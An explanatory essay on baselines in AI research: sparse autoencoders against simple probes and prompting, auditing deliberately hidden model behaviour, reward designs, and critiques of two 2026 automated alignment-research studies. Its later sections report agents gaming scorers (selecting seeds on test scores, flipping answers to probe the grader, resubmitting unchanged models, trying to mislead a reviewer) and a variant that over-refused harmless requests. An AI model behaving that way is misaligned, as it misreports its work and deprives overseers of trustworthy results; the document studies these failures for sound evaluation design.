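A research agent might also work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. People hope to use interpretability tools to detect when a model is lying or pursuing a hidden goal. There is often no established method to compare a new tool with, so its inventors may never test it against a very simple one. Since 2025, researchers have compared sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools, with simple methods, and the simple methods have mostly performed better.

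A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers called activations. Most concepts seem to involve many of these numbers at once, so a person can't find "baseball" by looking at a single number.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns the activations into a longer list that should be easier to read. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes the longer list z and then uses z to rebuild x:

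z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The function σ replaces small values with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many entries of z at once. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each one represents a single concept, but they don't specify the concepts in advance. After training, a language model labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

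### Prompts and averages in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting whether a passage contains a concept and at steering, which means making a model work a concept into its answers. It tested two layers in each of two small Gemma 2 models from Google, using 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of existing autoencoder features.

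For each concept they had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The simplest way to use these examples is to subtract one average from another:

w = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

To detect the concept, this method multiplies each activation by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. To steer the model, it adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes. Prompting is even simpler because it doesn't read or change the activations. For steering, Wu and colleagues put an instruction to include the concept before the user's request. For detection, they asked a language model how clearly the concept was present.

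The measure of detection was AUC, the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept (a), following the user's instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or zero if any of the three is zero, so an answer that repeats "baseball" and ignores the question scores zero.

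| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. A linear probe learns a weight for each activation to predict whether a concept is present. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' new method, learns detection and steering together.

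Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin. The difference of averages, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were practically tied for first at detection, but the linear probe was one of the worst methods for steering. The strongest simple method therefore depends on the task, even when the models and concepts are the same.

The autoencoder did poorly at detection mostly because of its labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples instead of the labels to choose the feature, its AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. The same change did not improve steering.

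The detection scores are also weaker evidence about the inside of the model than they seem, because a classifier that only counted the words in each passage scored 0.914, about as well as the autoencoder with the better-chosen feature. Wu and colleagues note that word counts exploit statistical quirks in text written by a language model.

The comparison was biased both for and against the autoencoders. The concepts came from the autoencoders' labels, which should have helped them. But many labels described single tokens instead of broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor result to those labels. For the smaller model, they also had to use autoencoders trained on the version from before instruction tuning.

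### Better labels for the autoencoder

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench did not give autoencoders a fully fair test. They replaced the automatic feature labels with ones based on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. After removing rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

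Steering with these features did worse than prompting, but on several forums it scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, a big improvement on the autoencoders' earlier result. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their procedure on one layer and seven forums and also tested it on another layer and four other forums, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from tuning on the test data.

The tie with LoRA is less convincing, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run it on the new topics. They did rerun prompting, and its score rose too, possibly because the new labels were easier to understand. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. They also compared a selected group of well-matched features with LoRA's average over concepts not selected for ease of steering.

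Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the autoencoder more than Wu and colleagues did in AxBench. They chose each steering strength using about 15 answers at each of 20 strengths, whereas Wu and colleagues used five answers at each of 14. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The study is good evidence that AxBench tested a weak version of autoencoder steering, but showing that a strong version matches LoRA would require running both on the same concepts.

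Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage, since developers train models to follow prompts. Prompting is still a fair baseline for someone who just wants the model to talk about baseball. The advantage matters more to a researcher checking whether a feature's label is right, because activating the feature and seeing what the model writes tests the label directly.

### Tuned probes on 113 datasets

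With plenty of clean data, a linear probe on the original activations should be hard to beat at detection. It can use any linear combination of those activations, whereas autoencoder features capture them imperfectly. But if the features are real concepts, a probe trained on them should be less likely to overfit when data is scarce or noisy.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper had put a headline on its front page. The probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were five classifiers trained on the raw activations, with ten hyperparameter settings each.

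Their "quiver of arrows" test measures whether it helps to have autoencoder probes as an extra option. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with only the ordinary methods and once with the autoencoder probes added. When data was plentiful, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score because it sometimes gets the best validation score by luck.

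The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling up to half of the examples, or testing on data of a different kind. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful advantage on average under any of these conditions. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation of it.

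Two choices in the study may have slightly biased the results. Using the layer where the ordinary methods did best could have hurt the autoencoders, while choosing the type of autoencoder partly by its test scores could have helped them.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Their probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage instead of only its value at the last token. They also gave the ordinary probe the highest value of each raw activation. This comparison was unfair to the ordinary probe because a high feature value is supposed to mean that a concept appeared somewhere in the passage, whereas a single raw activation usually has no such meaning.

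When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probe look at the whole passage, the share of datasets on which it beat ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole passage:

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t, and both sums run over all tokens. The probe learns q, a list of numbers that determines how much each token counts, and v, a list that determines whether that token points to "yes" or "no". Against this probe, the autoencoder's win rate dropped to 8.7%.

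In a blog post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that early results repeatedly looked good for autoencoders, but the gains disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They kept going even though they had wanted the autoencoders to win. An agent rewarded for its margin over the baseline would have had good reason to stop at 19.6%.

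The autoencoders did better at exposing errors in data. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as correct. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, also found such sentences, but on the mislabelled sentences the feature agreed more often with the majority vote of three language models, which served as the correct answer.

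### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They used about 4,000 training prompts. Some wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, while others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. They then tested the probes on prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new innocent requests.

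A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes using a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes using several features, up to 50, were close to perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but less reliable on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Neglect of the complex method can't explain this result, because the team had made the autoencoders itself and trained new versions on chatbot conversations for this task. The new versions closed only about half of the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on new prompts than one trained on the originals, but only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts.

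The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of its features responded to question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A probe could have scored well in training by detecting question marks, so the team removed formatting differences like this from the data. The linear probe also benefited from this fix, so its score partly depends on the autoencoder.

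The team decided to give less priority to improving autoencoders because of several results, including AxBench, the 113-dataset study, and a 2024 paper by Farrell and colleagues on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). According to Kantamneni and colleagues, that paper found that autoencoder features were less effective than existing methods for removing knowledge about bioweapons.

These studies are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the Google DeepMind report and the 113-dataset study. Both studies and AxBench relied mainly on the same public collection of autoencoders, so a flaw in that collection could have affected all three. However, the 113-dataset study also repeated its main experiments on another model with different autoencoders.

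Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that probing is the wrong test, because even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. One of the team replied that a tool justified by its usefulness should work on tasks people care about, and that a narrow loss would have been less worrying than the large gap they found.

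Marks would accept a test in which people read the labels and discard features that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to rank the features by relevance. Dropping the lower-ranked features raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but these gains were much smaller than the drops in score when the data changed.

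### Networks that have learned nothing

All of these tests had right answers. Researchers also judge autoencoders by how well a language model can explain their features, a measure for which there may be no rival method to compare with. They can instead compare the result with that of an untrained network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and had a language model explain a sample of the features. To score each explanation, they marked tokens in a text and asked the model which marks fit the explanation.

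Scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped, but on small models the randomised versions scored lower. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing, so high scores on the test are not automatic.

The explanations of features in the randomised networks could still be correct, because most of those features responded to only one token or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to explain, but it reflects the text and not anything the network has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the explanation score did not capture this difference. Word counts did well in AxBench for much the same reason, since the words in a passage often indicate its subject.

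Saliency maps highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested them by randomising the classifier's weights. Some methods still produced much the same map, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the classifier had learned.

A stricter check uses artificial data whose true features are known. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs this way. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An agent rewarded for accurate reconstruction could therefore score well with an autoencoder that misses most of the true features.

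### Finding hidden behaviour by asking

Auditors of AI models look for bad behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. To test auditing tools, researchers train a model to behave in some unusual way and to hide that behaviour, then see whether an investigating agent finds it. The simple method is to question the model and read its answers.

*AuditBench* (2026) gave an agent one tool at a time in addition to its normal abilities. The most successful tools used only the audited model's inputs and outputs but gave the questioning more structure. Tools that read the model's activations helped on some models but did worse than the best input-output tools. How much a tool helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

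Researchers can also credit a tool with success that came partly from questioning the model. *Pando* (2026) calls this the "elicitation confounder". Suppose an auditor finds the hidden behaviour in 40% of models with 20 questions, and in 60% with 20 questions and a tool that reads activations. If 100 questions without the tool also reach 60%, the tool reduces the number of questions needed but may not find anything that questions can't. *Pando* addresses this by giving each model a known decision rule and controlling both the number of questions and whether the model explains itself.

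*Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures each tool by how much better an agent predicts a model's behaviour with the tool than without it. It also cautions that success with deliberately trained behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. This applies to the simple method too, since a question that exposes a planted quirk may not expose a habit the model picked up in ordinary training.

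Marks describes being similarly surprised in an auditing game he worked on, where searching text by its meaning was a good baseline. He concluded that it is easier than he had realised to understand training data without interpretability tools.

### Testing discovery and explanation

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts somebody has already thought of. An autoencoder needs no labels and can reveal unexpected ones, such as the question marks in Google DeepMind's data. Comparing the two methods on a known concept does not measure this advantage.

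Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to such surprises. He sees more value in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. A model might, for instance, report what it believes or what it expects people to believe. If the two match on every question whose answer people can check, no labelled example separates them, so nobody can train a probe to tell them apart.

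Marks's own evidence for this comes from a classifier of people's biographies that relied on gender. He and his colleagues removed that reliance by switching off autoencoder features, without using any examples labelled by gender. Simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones. He still thinks the general argument holds, because few other methods could be tried on the task without labels.

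In reply, another participant doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The objection is reasonable, because six months of work on an interpretability tool should be compared with six months of collecting better examples.

Researchers could test whether a tool helps with discovery by planting errors in several datasets and counting how many an investigator finds in a fixed time, with and without the tool. Kantamneni and Engels suspect that autoencoders might perform best on such a test, because software for browsing autoencoder features already exists. They also think that their own method, which uses a linear probe to find misleading patterns, could miss a pattern that was only the second or third most important in a dataset.

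### Setting a baseline without an established best method

When a task has no agreed best method, a designer can measure the agent against a whole set of simple ones. The quiver test can be turned into a reward for this purpose:

reward = test score with the new method in the set − test score without it

As before, validation data determines which method to use on each task. A method that beats prompting but always loses to a linear probe gets no credit.

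This reward is also positive for a method that is useful only in some cases. Suppose a linear probe scores 95 on one task and 80 on another, and a new method scores 85 and 90. Both average 87.5, so the new method would get no reward if only the averages were compared. A set that contains both can reach 95 and 90, an average of 92.5, so the new method gets a reward of five points for the improvement over the probe alone.

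The designer should choose the baselines, because an agent could leave out the strongest one. They should include methods that seem too simple to bother with, since even Google DeepMind's specialists were surprised by how well a linear probe worked. Steering methods should be compared with at least a written instruction and a difference of averages. Detection methods should be compared with a tuned linear probe and a classifier that counts words, and auditing tools with an agent that gets the same time and number of questions but no special tool.

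The simplest alternatives to unlearning are telling the model not to discuss the topic and filtering out forbidden answers. Both leave the knowledge in the model. They are fair baselines if the goal is to stop people from getting that knowledge through a hosted chatbot, but not if outsiders can download the model and remove the safeguards. For a hosted chatbot, the designer should also test every method with adaptive attacks.

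The designer also has to remeasure the simple methods for each new model. In AxBench, prompting's average steering score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders' score barely changed.

If an agent is rewarded for explaining a network's features, the designer can subtract the score its method gets on a randomised copy of the network. A method that scores 0.80 on the trained network and 0.78 on the randomised copy would then earn only 0.02. As with other baselines, the agent shouldn't run the randomised copy itself.

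## Choosing a design and auditing a claimed gain

Someone who wants to reward an agent for an improvement can let the agent run the baseline, freeze a reference in advance, have an independent tuner strengthen the baseline, or measure the agent against its own previous best. The table compares these four options. Its point figures come from the toy model, assuming the agent has 50 runs and its new method is no better than the old one.

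| | Agent-run baseline | Frozen reference | Independent tuner | Own previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent weaken it? | Yes, by tuning it less or reporting a bad run | No, but an agent that chooses its task can pick one with a weak reference | No, if the tuner works separately | Only by starting badly, if it supplies the first version |
| Does tuning alone earn reward? | Yes, about 4.5 points | About 0.5 points if the reference had 30 runs, none on average if it had 50 | None on average if both sides have equal budgets | Yes, about 4.5 points from an average starting run, and lucky scores count too |
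| Does it age? | It may be out of date from the start, because agents often pick older methods | Yes, as better methods appear | Little, if the tuner may use newly published improvements | It rises with the agent's work but ignores progress elsewhere |
| What does it cost? | A few of the agent's runs | One search, reused for every attempt | A new search for each new problem | Almost nothing beyond rescoring |
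| What does it need? | Full logs and someone to check them | A task known in advance and a protected test | Rules on what counts as the old method, and scores hidden from both sides | A fixed start, fresh test data and an outside comparison |

### Which arrangements to combine

A frozen reference is usually enough for a task that stays the same, such as speeding up one training script, as long as the old method got as many runs as the agent will have.

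If the agent picks its own problems, the designer needs an independent tuner for the baselines. Tuning every baseline would be expensive, so the designer could first compare each attempt with a quick reference and use the tuner only for attempts that beat it. More tuning of the baseline can only shrink the agent's margin, so attempts that fall short of the quick reference don't need it.

When an agent works on a single program for a long time, comparing each change with its own previous best helps it decide which changes to keep. The reward should still come from the final program's margin over a frozen reference, measured on test data that wasn't used to make those decisions.

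In safety research, a fixed set of attacks can serve as the quick reference, and a separate attacker replaces the tuner. For a new interpretability tool, the reference can be a set of simple methods.

Agents should still run baselines, because otherwise they can't tell whether they are making progress, but those scores shouldn't enter the reward.

### Six questions about a reported gain

A reader judging a claimed gain usually had no say in how the comparison was designed. These six questions cover most of the problems described so far. The reader can often answer the early ones from the paper and its logs alone, but may need new runs to answer the last two.

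1. Who tuned the baseline? If the people or agents who benefit from a large margin also ran the baseline, look for a score that somebody else measured.
2. With what budget? Count every run on each side, including runs for abandoned ideas, and check that the search range suited each method. With full logs, a reader can compare the methods at the smaller of the two budgets.
3. How does the baseline compare with the best known value? Find the highest published score for the same method on the same data, then the highest for any method. A baseline well below the first figure was probably badly tuned or badly implemented.
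4. Whose test data was it? Somebody other than the method's builder should hold the answers and compute the final score.
5. How many submissions did the builder make? If there were many, retrain the chosen method with new random seeds and score it once on fresh data.
6. Does the gain transfer? Try both the new method and the baseline on other datasets and on larger models.

A bad answer makes a gain uncertain but doesn't prove it false. For example, a flaw that could have added only three points can't explain a 20-point margin.

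The sixth question requires results for the baseline as well as the new method, because a change of data can hurt both. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict which answers people prefer, using labels from a weaker model. On familiar data, its best method did as well as training on correct labels. On new data, it scored 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels for that data. But a model trained on correct labels for the familiar data fell nearly as far behind, so the weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points of the gap. Without that comparison, a reader would have blamed the method for a loss that came mostly from the change of data.

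### Weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

The study in which nine Claude agents reached 0.97 and two researchers reached 0.23 is a good case for the audit because the two sides' efforts differed so much. The problem comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They train a strong model on labels from a weak one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Their score, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses, is

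performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap between them. With the same teacher and ceiling, recovering 0.23 of the gap would mean a student accuracy of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

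The two researchers who tuned the four earlier methods had also built the agents, so they weren't neutral, but their low score isn't suspicious in itself. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and Burns and colleagues, using other models, also did particularly badly on that kind of task. On ordinary language tasks, they recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with an extra term that encouraged confident predictions.

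The budgets are hard to compare. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The costs are closer. The agents cost about $18,000, including computing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), and at that rate 112 hours would cost $16,800 before computing. But the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. A cleaner control would give a team of agents the four earlier methods and 800 hours to tune them.

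Wen and colleagues kept the test answers off the agents' machines and scored their predictions on a separate server, but the agents could submit as often as they liked and saw a score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

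The agents found other shortcuts. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, submit again and see whether the score went up. Agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. On a maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified entries that used such shortcuts. Neither the summary nor the study estimates how much picking seeds added to the 0.97.

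Luck alone probably can't explain the whole lead. Suppose the performance gap is 20 points, the test has 2,000 questions, and the agents made 1,000 submissions, all as good as the researchers' best. The highest score would overstate the true accuracy by about 3.5 points, which would add 0.17 to the performance gap recovered, compared with the actual lead of 0.74. Extracting answers, or repeatedly selecting models and training on their output, could add more than 0.17, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of scale.

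The ceiling may also have been too low for some methods. One method that scored 0.93 combined the predictions of 16 trained models. If the ceiling was a single model, as in the original definition, some of that score came from averaging predictions, and doing the same for the ceiling would have raised it too.

The transfer results are mixed. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new datasets, retuning the hyperparameters but changing nothing else. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding.

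Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects them accordingly. The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 seems not to have been tried on the production system. Wen and colleagues think they may have failed to get a clear enough signal from the larger model, since they tried only one way of asking for its preferences.

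The evidence supports the claim that agents found methods much better than four tuned earlier ones for one pair of small models. The result on maths makes it unlikely that these methods only overfitted the first test. The 0.97 figure is probably too high. The comparison doesn't support Wen and colleagues' broader claim that the agents outperform human researchers, because nobody gave researchers 800 hours and an open choice of method. Anthropic is more cautious, saying that the result doesn't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists and that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

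### Ten alignment failures, August 2026

Chen and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to work on separately, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each problem, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a way of training the behaviour out of a small open model. Three to five benchmarks measured each problem, and the score on each was

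share of gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

where "untrained" means before the agents' training and 1 is a perfect score. On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so a trained model that scored 0.75 would have closed 41% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Their best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking.

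The agents couldn't weaken this baseline, because a separate program measured it. But the baseline is the untrained model, which is easy to beat. Any existing safety training that helped on every benchmark would also score above zero, so closing 82% of the gap on deception doesn't show that the agents improved on published methods.

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues ran something close to an equal-budget control. They repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could use and compared the best results after 150 attempts.

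| What the agents could use | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 16.5% |
| Any training method | 23.3% |

Persistence alone therefore doesn't explain the 23.3%, since agents with as many attempts at ordinary fine-tuning didn't come close to it. Each row is a single run, and Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as a case study.

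The comparison with people is much less even. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers couldn't run or revise their proposals, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per problem and saw a score after each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas.

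Much of that record could be due to the agents making more attempts. On deception, the agents tried 163 methods and people submitted six ideas. If all 169 had been equally promising, the agents would have had a 96% chance (163/169) of producing the best one. The same calculation for all seven problems gives the agents about a 77% chance of winning every one. It assumes the attempts were independent, but the agents built on their earlier results, which was a further advantage the researchers didn't have.

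The choice of summary figure also affects how large a gain looks. In a chart on deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, an average of the best results from several runs, with 20% for the average human idea. The best human idea closed 68% of the gap, compared with 82% for the agents' best method in the main run. The scoring was also harsh on untested proposals. An idea got zero if it failed to improve one benchmark or harmed the model's other abilities too much, even though a researcher might have fixed the problem if they could have run the idea once.

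Chen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct, and that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title, and its abstract calls the human methods "one-shot". Both versions still say that the agents' methods outperform the researchers' ideas. That is true of the ideas as submitted, but it is weak evidence of what the researchers could have done with 150 attempts.

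In a better-matched test, agents started from a human idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the starting idea matters less than the search that follows, at least when all the agents have the published literature.

The agents never saw the test examples, and one benchmark per problem was hidden from them entirely. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. If training had no effect, the chance of ten wins out of ten would be about one in a thousand.

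A single hidden benchmark can fail to show that a method works only narrowly. In a separate run on prompt injection, the agents worked on only one benchmark and closed 71% of its gap. Their method scored 69% on the usual hidden benchmark but −12% and 2% on two others. Anyone who checked only the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method worked generally. Chen and colleagues recommend giving agents as many benchmarks as possible.

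Chen and colleagues also checked the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and excluded 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent copied a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer; some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method. Excluding these attempts doesn't remove the effect of luck, because choosing the best of 150 different methods benefits from the same noise without breaking any rule. They also warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might get past their monitor.

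Chen and colleagues also checked the methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the result from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem, and on larger models too. But the methods at the top of the leaderboard did little better than those in the middle. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the noise. Much of the later improvement in benchmark scores may therefore have brought no extra safety, though Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of two problems.

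Claude models also did most of the checking. One version proposed the training methods and reviewed the code, and another played both the auditor and the judge in Petri. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that models with shared weights and training are likely to make related mistakes, so several favourable results may be weaker evidence than they seem. They also point out that safety researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced AI will behave well once deployed. Someone has to judge how much evidence a good benchmark score gives of that, and a stronger baseline doesn't help with this judgement.

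The claim that the methods preserve general abilities needs qualifying. A method failed the check on general abilities only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The revised paper says that the methods "largely" preserve abilities. In a larger experiment that targeted ten failures at once, the highest-scoring version of a 32-billion-parameter model closed 48% of the gap, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the checks closed 21.6%.

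Finally, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The best method used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment training. The result is impressive for so little data, but the efficiency figure isn't a fair comparison, because the agent optimised the same kind of audit that produced its score, while production training has to cover far more than these ten failures. The early version had also already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall, and they didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.
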